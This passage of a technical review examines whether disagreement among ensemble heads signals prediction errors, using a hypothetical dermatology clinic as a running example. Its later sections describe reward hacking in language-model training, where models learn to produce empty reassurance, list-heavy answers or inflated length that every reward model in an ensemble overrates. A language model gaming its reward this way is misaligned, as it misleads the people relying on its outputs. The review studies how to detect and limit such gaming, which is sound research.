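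The other method, average thresholded confidence, needs no ensemble. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar photos above it equals the accuracy on those photos, then uses the share of shifted photos above it as the estimate of accuracy on the shifted photos. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photos collected in the same way as ImageNet, its error was 3.02%, against 8.44% for agreement. It was also far better on several excluded shifts, such as ImageNet photos with random noise (13% against 50%). But on product photos of household objects its error was 84%, against 15% for agreement, so neither method is safe to use alone.

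Larger tests have given discouraging results for label-free estimates in general. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods, including agreement-on-the-line and thresholded confidence, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts, such as new camera locations or styles. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes such failures to taking all the evidence from the model under evaluation, whose predictions become biased under shift, and adds a second, more general model. Extra heads on the same backbone are a poor substitute for a second model because they share the backbone's features and therefore many of its biases.

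### Ranking single predictions

For individual photos, the baseline for disagreement is the confidence of a single head, which needs no extra computation. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) compares the two directly on frozen features. Kalita and Singh trained linear heads on four image networks, using CIFAR-10 photos, outdoor scenes and retinal scans, and scored how well different measures separated wrong predictions from right ones on unaltered test images.

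A single head's confidence had an AUROC of 0.851, and the confidence of a five-head ensemble's averaged prediction had 0.854. Kalita and Singh also computed the heads' mutual information and how often the heads agreed. They list confidence as the ensemble's best score, so neither measure of disagreement can have exceeded 0.854.

A high AUROC for disagreement alone wouldn't show that it adds information beyond confidence. The variance of a predicted probability is largest near 0.5, so disagreement partly repeats confidence and would rank errors fairly well even if the differences between the heads' weights were completely uninformative. Disagreement adds information only if, among photos with equal confidence, the heads disagree more about the ones they get wrong.

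Kalita and Singh ran this kind of test on a related signal, the change in a single model's outputs when a photo is slightly rotated, blurred or otherwise altered. They grouped photos by margin, the gap between the two highest class scores. Within groups, the size of the change separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.515. The clinic could run the same test on its heads by sorting a few hundred labelled photos into confidence bands and computing the AUROC of disagreement within each band.

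Confidence alone can already support a useful rule for when to refer a photo to a doctor. In a typical run, about 600 of 1,000 photos had a confidence of at least 0.90, and about 15 of those predictions were wrong. Accepting only those 600 photos would give a selective accuracy (accuracy on the accepted photos) of 97.5%. An ensemble would have to find many of those 15 errors to be worth using.

Corrupted photos make confidence less reliable, so other signals could help more. On frozen backbones with CIFAR-10, corruption lowered the AUROC of confidence from 0.883 to 0.815, but adding measures of stability under small alterations did not improve on a model that already used confidence and margin. In a separate set of fully trained networks, the same measures did help under image noise, where confidence was most inflated. They raised AUROC by 0.13 when the combined score was fitted on labelled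 examples of the same corruption, but by only 0.002 when it was fitted on other families of corruption. These experiments did not test head ensembles, but the result is a reason to test any second signal on a kind of shift that was not used to tune it.

Feature-space distance beat plain heads at OOD detection, but *ShiftGuard* (2026) found that it was weaker than confidence at ranking a classifier's errors on ten everyday classes, and that combining it with confidence and entropy made the ranking worse. Most of those errors were confusions such as mistaking dogs for cats, which can happen even with familiar kinds of images.

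The strongest result for disagreement comes from Khan and Šiljak, whose robot predictors had no built-in confidence estimate to compare it with. Even in familiar conditions, disagreement's AUROC for finding the worst quarter of errors fell from 0.77 one step ahead to 0.62 by about fifteen steps, when each forecast built on the predictors' earlier ones. Disagreement can look better when averaged over all steps, because it and the error both grow with time, and a simple step counter ranked the errors just as well.

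### Would one better model do as well?

Doubts about what disagreement adds are older than these experiments with heads. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether ensembles of whole networks do anything that a single stronger network can't. They split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

U(averaged prediction) = variance of the predictions + average U(individual prediction),

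where U = 1 − Σ p² over the classes, and the variance is summed over classes. Two networks that give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have an individual uncertainty of 0.18 each and a variance of 0.32. The two parts add up to 0.5, which is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, (0.5, 0.5).

As expected, the variance was higher on shifted photos than on familiar ones, but the individual networks were also less certain about shifted photos. When Abe and colleagues compared photos with equal individual uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same on both kinds. Across ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, the remaining difference was a few percentage points or not statistically significant. The rise in disagreement therefore added little information about the shift beyond the networks' individual uncertainty.

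They also found that a larger network improved predictions on many of the same photos as an ensemble did. They measured improvement by Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. On CIFAR-10, the gains on each photo from a ResNet-18 ensemble and from a single, wider network had a correlation of 0.81.

These shifts kept the original classes, so the study doesn't show what whole networks would do with a carpet. It also compares familiar photos with shifted ones, not correct predictions with wrong ones. The case for an ensemble is even weaker for heads. An ensemble's Brier score is better than its members' average score by exactly the variance of their predictions, which can be very small for plain heads. If ten heads typically differ from their average by one percentage point on a two-class task, averaging them improves the score by 0.0002.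 The clinic might gain more from looking for a better backbone.

### When every head makes the same mistake

Heads can all make the same confident mistake if they rely on a feature that stops predicting the label. Suppose the clinic's backbone provides two features, each either +1 or −1. One records whether the lesion looks irregular and the other whether a ruler lies next to it. Half of the 900 training lesions are malignant. Irregularity matches the diagnosis in 70% of the photos, but the ruler's presence matches it in 95%, because doctors mostly measure lesions that worry them. If the two features err independently, the best weights are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 for irregularity and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the ruler.

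A regular-looking lesion next to a ruler then has a logit of 2.94 − 0.85 = 2.10, or a predicted probability of malignancy of 0.89. This matches the training data, where about 144 photos show this combination and 128 of those lesions are malignant. With so many examples, the predictions of anchored heads with target noise and λ = 1 have a standard deviation of only about 0.02.

Now the clinic sends its model to a hospital that puts a ruler next to every lesion, so the ruler no longer helps predict the diagnosis. Only 30% of regular-looking lesions there are malignant, but every head still gives them a probability of malignancy of about 0.89, and the heads classify every lesion as malignant. If half of the lesions are malignant there too, accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, while agreement stays at practically 100%. The average standard deviation of the heads' probabilities rises only from 0.010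 to 0.012. Average confidence is 93%, which is just as misleading.

Anchors don't help here because the training data cover both features. They would help if irregularity and the ruler had always coincided in training. The feature vector of a regular lesion next to a ruler would then be orthogonal to that of every training photo, and the heads' logits for it would have a standard deviation of 1.4, with probabilities typically between 0.2 and 0.8. Disagreement can therefore show that the training data don't determine which of two cues to use, but not that a cue that was reliable in training has stopped working.

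How much two predictors can reveal about each other's mistakes depends on how strongly those mistakes are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of language models that judge whether claims are true. If the two wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, they both accept it with probability

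p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two predictors have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation ρ, their disagreement reveals a share (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of each predictor's errors. At p = 0.1, this is 90% for independent errors, 45% for ρ = 0.5 and 9% for ρ = 0.9. Collapsed heads on one backbone have an error correlation close to 1, so their disagreement would reveal almost none of their errors.

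Heads trained on different backbones can still make correlated errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained linear heads on the internal features of 15 language models and found an average error correlation of 0.28 between heads on different models. For one type of head, the correlation was 0.36 when the two models came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families, but pairs from different families accepted the same false claim only slightly less often (8.9% compared with 9.8%). For the other type of head, shared errors were slightly more common across families.

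They then tried to pick out the false claims among those that both heads accepted. A score based on the heads' confidence had an AUROC of 0.77, so agreement at low confidence deserves less trust than agreement at high confidence. A detector trained on labelled examples reached 0.82, but such detectors fell to 0.64–0.66 on datasets they had not trained on. Using features from both models was no better than using one model's.

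Heads can also share mistakes when the proportions of the labels differ between the training data and the new data. Suppose 10% of the clinic's training lesions are malignant, and all ten heads give a certain lesion a probability of about 0.3. At a referral hospital where half of the lesions are malignant, the odds should be nine times as high, for a probability of 0.79. The heads agree on "benign", and they are probably wrong. If the new proportion is known, adding ln 9 to every logit corrects the error.

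Kalita and Singh observed this problem with retinal scans. Scans showing drusen, which are deposits under the retina, made up 8% of the training set and 25% of the test set. Heads on a frozen ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the drusen cases, and their wrong answers were as stable under small alterations as their other answers. Averaged over several networks, correcting for the new proportions raised the share recognised from 14% to 53%.

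Predictors can also be wrong together because they make little use of the evidence in their features, as in the robot experiment of Khan and Šiljak. The predictors' disagreement fell on the slippery floor, but feature collapse does not seem to be the reason, because a small classifier could tell slippery from normal floors using the same frozen features, with an AUROC of 0.77 (though it may have picked up other differences in how the scenes unfolded). Each predictor saw three consecutive frames, but replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes all visible motion, changed the error on the slippery floor by less than 3%. All the training data had the same friction, so the predictors did not have to learn how the block slides.

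Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not fix this, since its members would have nothing to disagree about. That is plausible for members that differ only in their starting weights and training data. But the experiment does not show this for randomized prior functions, which could make each member respond to motion in its own random way. Khan and Šiljak list such priors as a test for future work.

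The gap between each forecast and what the camera then recorded did double on the slippery floor. In the clinic, the equivalent of that recording is a biopsy result. At the hospital with the rulers, biopsies of 20 lesions would reveal about ten errors instead of the one the clinic expected, even though all ten heads agreed on every lesion.

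## Tests in exploration and in reward models

Another way to test disagreement is to act on it and see whether the decisions improve. In exploration, an agent seeks out situations where its heads disagree, because it can learn most there. In reward models, which score a language model's answers, disagreement is usually a reason for caution. Few of these tests use a frozen backbone, so it matters which layers the ensemble members shared and whether those layers were still training.

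### Why an agent that has seen no reward needs a prior

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward. Many agents learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given state. An agent with an ensemble of value functions can explore by Thompson sampling. It picks one member at random at the start of each episode and takes the actions with the highest value under that member until the episode ends. When members disagree, the agent goes to different places in different episodes.

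Without priors, members that have only seen rewards of zero may all predict zero everywhere, which gives the agent no reason to go anywhere new. Prior functions keep the members' predictions different in unvisited states and raise the apparent value of those states. A random function is negative as often as positive, but the apparent value still rises because the agent picks the action with the highest predicted value. If two actions have independent normal prior values with mean zero and standard deviation s, the larger averages 0.56s. In well-visited states, training has cancelled the prior and removed this bonus.

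Osband and colleagues tested the idea in 2018 on a grid with N rows and N columns. The agent starts at the top left, drops one row per step and moves left or right. Moving right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and moving left carries none. The agent gets the only positive reward, 1, by moving right at every step. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 2ᴺ episodes, or about once in a million for N = 20. Repeating one action doesn't work, because the action that moves the agent right varies from cell to cell.

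Osband and colleagues compared three ensembles of 20 small networks with no shared layers. One used only bootstrap resampling, one also anchored each network to its starting weights, and one instead added a prior function to each network. On grids up to N = 60, only the ensemble with prior functions worked on the large ones, and its learning time grew roughly as N³. Anchoring gave little or no benefit at any strength. Anchors and prior functions are equivalent for linear heads, so the difference must come from the hidden layers. They suspect that penalizing the weights of a large network is a poor way to control its output.

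In a second test, the agent had to swing up a pole hanging from a cart. It earned reward only while the pole was upright, balanced and centred, and it was penalized for moving the cart. The ensemble with prior functions learned the task, while none of the other methods achieved a positive score. The scale of the prior mattered here too. With a small prior, the agent soon converged on standing still, and with a large one it took longer to learn.

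The third test, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, is the closest to a head ensemble because the members shared a convolutional network to save computation. Even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. Prior functions were again critical to successful exploration, in results averaged over three seeds. But the shared layers were trained on the game rather than frozen, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a backbone has discarded details that matter.

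Exploration also requires disagreement about later states to spread to earlier ones. Suppose room A leads to room B without a reward, and two members value B at 0.8 and −0.2. If each member trains its value for A on its own value for B, they disagree about A by the same amount, and one of them will lead the agent through A to B. If both train on the average, 0.3, they will agree about A, and the agent can't tell from A that the value of B is uncertain. Osband and colleagues therefore train each member on its own targets.

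### Keeping disagreement between clusters of data

An ordinary random network can be a poor choice of prior function. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) sampled a smooth random curve in three narrow clusters of 50 points each and trained ensembles on the samples. A ten-member ensemble without priors made confident but wrong predictions in the gaps between the clusters, and adding ordinary random networks as priors didn't help.

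The random networks were almost straight lines over the range of the data. If the trainable part is about as smooth, cancelling such a line at two clusters also cancels it between them. Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced these networks with a sum of m cosine waves:

g(x) = √(2/m) · Σ cos(ωᵢᵀx + bᵢ).

The phases bᵢ are random, and the frequencies ωᵢ are normal draws with standard deviation 1/ℓ. The values of g at two inputs a distance d apart then have correlation exp(−d²/2ℓ²). With ℓ = 1, this is 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 3. The prior's values at the clusters are therefore poor predictors of its values in a wide gap, so members that cancel the prior at the clusters still disagree in the gap.

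Linear heads on frozen features have the same weakness as the straight lines. If a new input's features lie halfway between those of two training photos, a linear head's output is the average of its outputs for the two photos. Heads that agree on both photos must therefore agree on the new input, whatever their anchors. A cosine prior on the features could make them disagree there, if distance in feature space reflects real similarity and the trainable part is flexible enough to cancel the prior on familiar inputs. Diaz-Bone and colleagues leave learned features and images to future work.

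They also tested the priors on eight standard regression datasets. They sorted each dataset by one input variable, held out the middle third as unfamiliar, and measured how well disagreement separated familiar points from unfamiliar ones with large prediction errors. The table's second measure is the correlation between disagreement and error size over all test points.

| Ensemble | AUROC for unfamiliar points | Correlation with error |
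|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, no prior | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Ordinary random networks as priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Cosine priors, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Cosine priors, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The cosine priors were best at detecting novelty, but the bootstrap's disagreement correlated best with error. On power plant data, cosine priors with ℓ = 0.25 had a novelty AUROC of 0.907, against 0.557 for the bootstrap, yet both had a correlation with error of about zero. One likely reason the priors did worse on error overall is that they and their corrections were trained without labels, so their disagreement, unlike the bootstrap's, couldn't reflect where the labels were noisy or hard to fit.

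### From disagreement to exploration

Value functions add a further problem because their training targets include their own predictions for the next state. Suppose a step earns no reward and a member's prior function is 0.6 before the step and −0.2 after it. With a discount factor near 1, the trainable part must learn as though the step had earned a reward of about −0.8. These false rewards differ between members, and the errors spread from state to state.

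Diaz-Bone and colleagues avoid this in their algorithm, DEVOTE, by using separate networks. One learns the value from real rewards alone. A second learns to cancel the prior in visited states, so any remainder marks a state as unfamiliar. A third predicts how much unfamiliarity the agent will meet later. The agent explores by maximising the estimated value plus the present and future unfamiliarity. Because this target changes as the agent explores, the algorithm periodically moves the weights of the third network and of the exploring policy part of the way back to random values.

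The first comparisons removed all task rewards and measured how much of each environment the agent visited. DEVOTE covered more than every other method in a spiral maze and with a simulated running cheetah, and it matched the best of them on a 50 × 50 version of Osband's grid. Thompson sampling with ordinary random priors did well in the maze but gave little benefit in the other two environments.

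That poor result on the grid does not necessarily contradict the 2018 experiments, because the conditions were different. The new comparison allowed 500,000 steps, or 10,000 episodes, while the earlier one allowed up to 500,000 episodes. The new comparison also used a different learning algorithm and had no reward to find.

Two control tasks then combined exploration with reward. In one, a four-legged robot had to walk around a wall that blocked the direct way to its goal. In the other, a robot arm had to learn to lift a cube and then carry it to a target. Averaged over five seeds, DEVOTE earned the highest return in both tasks and reached the goals sooner. Random network distillation, which uses a single random network, also solved the walking task, but with the arm it moved the cube to fewer places than an agent with no exploration bonus.

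DEVOTE's success was not always due to the new prior. In the spiral maze, the periodic resets mattered most. On the grid, the type of prior made little difference, because the input encodes each cell separately and almost any random function gives different cells different outputs. The cosine prior mattered more for the cheetah, whose state has 17 dimensions.

### Epinets and the choice of what to label

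The epinet, the small add-on whose predictions vary with a random vector z, also works on language models. With it, the model's output for each class is

μ(x) + [h(φ(x), z) + α·h_P(φ(x), z)]ᵀz.

Here μ(x) is the base network's output, z is a vector of standard normal random numbers, h is the trainable part, h_P is the fixed prior and α scales the prior. If h and h_P did not depend on z, the variance across draws would be the squared length of h + αh_P. Training can therefore remove disagreement on familiar inputs by making h cancel αh_P. For a linear version with target noise, Osband and colleagues prove that the predictions approach exact Bayesian draws as the number of entries in z grows.

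They also prove that ordinary accuracy measures are not enough for decisions. A model with a small expected log-loss on single labels can still lead to choices no better than random guessing, whereas a small log-loss on joint predictions guarantees near-optimal choices. Suppose the clinic sees ten similar lesions, each with a probability of 0.5 of being malignant. If their diagnoses are independent, a biopsy of one gives no information about the other nine. If all ten share one unknown diagnosis, a single biopsy reveals it for all of them. The predictions for individual lesions are the same in both cases, but a biopsy is much more useful in the second.

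In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022), Osband, Asghari and colleagues used an epinet to choose which texts to label. They attached it to BERT, a language model with just over 100 million parameters. At each training step, they drew 40 candidate texts and trained on the four with the most disagreement. Across eight classification tasks, this matched a carefully tuned baseline while using about half as many labels on average.

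The controls make this some of the best evidence that disagreement is useful. The same epinet with randomly chosen texts did much worse, so its extra parameters don't explain the gain. Choosing the texts whose averaged predictions were most uncertain also worked less well, and on one large task it never reached the baseline. That method probably used labels on texts that were simply ambiguous. Ensembles and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, also greatly reduced the number of labels needed but took more computation. However, BERT continued to train, so its features could adapt to the new labels, which a frozen backbone would not allow.

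Later work applied epinets to reward models, which are trained on people's choices between two answers. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), the best method sampled each of the two answers according to its estimated probability of being the best available. It beat every method that used a reward model without uncertainty. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports needing much less human feedback with an algorithm that updates the reward model and the language model as choices come in. That algorithm combines an epistemic network, a rule for choosing informative comparisons, and a small upward nudge to each training signal, so its overall gain doesn't measure the value of the disagreement alone.

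### How optimisation leaves the training data behind

Suppose the clinic wants a language model to draft letters to patients. Doctors compare pairs of drafts, and a reward model learns to score the preferred draft higher. The usual model says that doctors prefer draft 2 to draft 1 with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(r₂ − r₁))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write drafts that score well.

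A draft can score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training favours both kinds. As it continues, the drafts also look less and less like the ones the doctors compared, so the scores become less reliable. This is overoptimisation, or reward hacking. The standard safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model. With penalty strength β, the optimal model writes draft y with probability proportional to

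π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability.

Suppose the original model writes ordinary letters 99% of the time and letters of empty reassurance 1% of the time. The reward model correctly gives the ordinary letters a score of 1, but it gives the empty ones 3 when they deserve 0. After optimisation, empty letters make up 7% of the output if β = 1, 36% if β = 0.5 and 97% if β = 0.25. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove more generally that the loss from an imperfect reward grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/β.

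An ensemble can help if its members err differently. If one of five reward models scores the empty letter 3 and the others score it 0, the average is 0.6, and with β = 0.25 empty letters make up only 0.2% of the output. If all five score it 3, the average is still 3 and the share is still 97%. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores would not help in that case, because it is zero when all five models agree.

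Raw disagreement between reward models can also be meaningless. Training uses only the difference between two scores for the same patient, so a head that scores two drafts 2 and 1 expresses the same preference as one that scores them 7 and 6, even though their scores for each draft differ by 5. *RewardUQ* warns that such arbitrary constants can inflate the standard deviation.

Linear heads are trained only on φ₂ − φ₁, the difference between the two drafts' features, so anchored heads disagree as much as they did before training along any direction that varies between patients but not between drafts. The clinic could avoid this by measuring the heads' disagreement about r₂ − r₁ instead of about each score.

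### Shared heads against separately trained reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that cautious ways of combining several reward models improved results, even when each had 1.3 billion parameters, about as many as the language model being trained. The reward models were separate, which takes a lot of memory.

In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tried three linear heads on one shared language model instead. They used the lowest of the three scores as the reward and judged the results with a larger reward model. With a single reward model, the larger model's score rose and then fell as training went on. Three heads largely prevented the fall and did about as well as three separate models, averaged over three seeds. They trained the shared model along with its heads, so this isn't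 a test of frozen features either.

In earlier, less encouraging work, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that linear heads on a shared backbone improved calibration for summaries, but that the heads' disagreement was only weakly related to their errors. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their task had more open-ended questions and therefore more epistemic uncertainty.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) provide the most informative comparison in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained the same language model from five different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences. This gave 25 reward models at each size, whose accuracies on familiar data typically differed by only about one percentage point. Yet when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. Models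 with the same pretraining agreed more often and scored each other's choices too highly.

They then built ensembles of five reward models. On a summarisation task with the largest models, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the original model's in 90% of cases when the ensemble members had different pretraining, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% when a single reward model was used. Even when members shared pretraining, all their layers were fine-tuned separately. Heads on one frozen backbone share more than that, so they would probably gain less from ensembling.

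### When every member rewards the same thing

Reinforcement learning reduced the agreement between these reward models, so their disagreement did respond to the shift. But it did not reveal several kinds of reward hacking, because every member of the ensemble favoured them. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was general quality, and they got shorter and left out numbers when the reward was factual accuracy.

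Linear heads show how this can happen even when their uncertainty is exact. Suppose doctors slightly prefer longer letters within the range they have seen, and the heads learn that each extra hundred words adds 0.5 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across heads. At L hundred words, length adds 0.5L on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05L. Subtracting one standard deviation still leaves 0.45L, so the longest letter scores highest even though disagreement grows with length. Taking the lowest of three scores has about the same effect, because it subtracts 0.85 standard deviations on average.

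If the penalty is instead c times the variance, the reward from length is 0.5L − 0.0025cL², which peaks at L = 100/c. With c = 10, letters stop growing at 1,000 words, but the doctors' comparisons don't determine c.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the adjustment from a principle instead of trying different ways to combine scores. It replaces the single score with a probability distribution and considers, for example, the worst case among distributions close to it. For normally distributed scores, this kind of worst case is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, though the multiple still depends on how close the distributions must be.

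Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that optimising for the average of n reward models approaches the ideal result as n grows, if the models' errors are unbiased. Shared errors do not average out. If the errors have equal variance and correlation ρ, averaging leaves a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/n of that variance. With a correlation of 0.3, ten models would leave 37%. With a correlation of 0.9, which seems plausible for similar heads on one backbone, ten would leave 91% and a thousand would leave 90%.

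### What a higher reward can show

An ensemble can improve results even if its disagreement is uninformative. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging the five scores, which ignores disagreement, usually worked as well, or nearly as well, as any other way of combining them. Cautious combinations, which do use disagreement, were slightly ahead only for smaller reward models on one summarisation task. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from errors cancelling out.

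To isolate the value of disagreement, the clinic would have to train its letter writer twice with the same heads, once on the average score and once with a penalty for disagreement. It could also shuffle the penalties among drafts with similar average scores. If training with the shuffled penalties produced equally good letters, the disagreement contained nothing useful beyond the average. The BERT experiment used a similar control by choosing texts at random, and choosing them by disagreement worked better.

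Reward is also weak evidence of whether the disagreement has the right size, because doubling every standard deviation and halving the penalty on it leaves the training unchanged, and researchers usually tune such settings for the best result. Diaz-Bone and colleagues, for example, chose the length scale of their prior separately for each environment after a preliminary comparison of how well the agent explored. The best value was 1 for the spiral maze and 7.5 for the cheetah.

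Poor results can be just as misleading. In a U-shaped maze, an agent without periodic resets stayed in the part it already knew, although the other arm was still unfamiliar. With resets, it moved on. The resets changed only the networks that acted on the unfamiliarity, not the one that measured it. Someone judging only by how far the agent got might have blamed the uncertainty estimate.

The amount of reward hacking found also depends on the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues first used a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the models it was judging. When they used a separate language model that had not seen those preferences, they found more reward hacking, with win rates falling as optimisation went further. The clinic would learn more by asking its doctors to compare the final letters than by training a larger reward model on their old choices.
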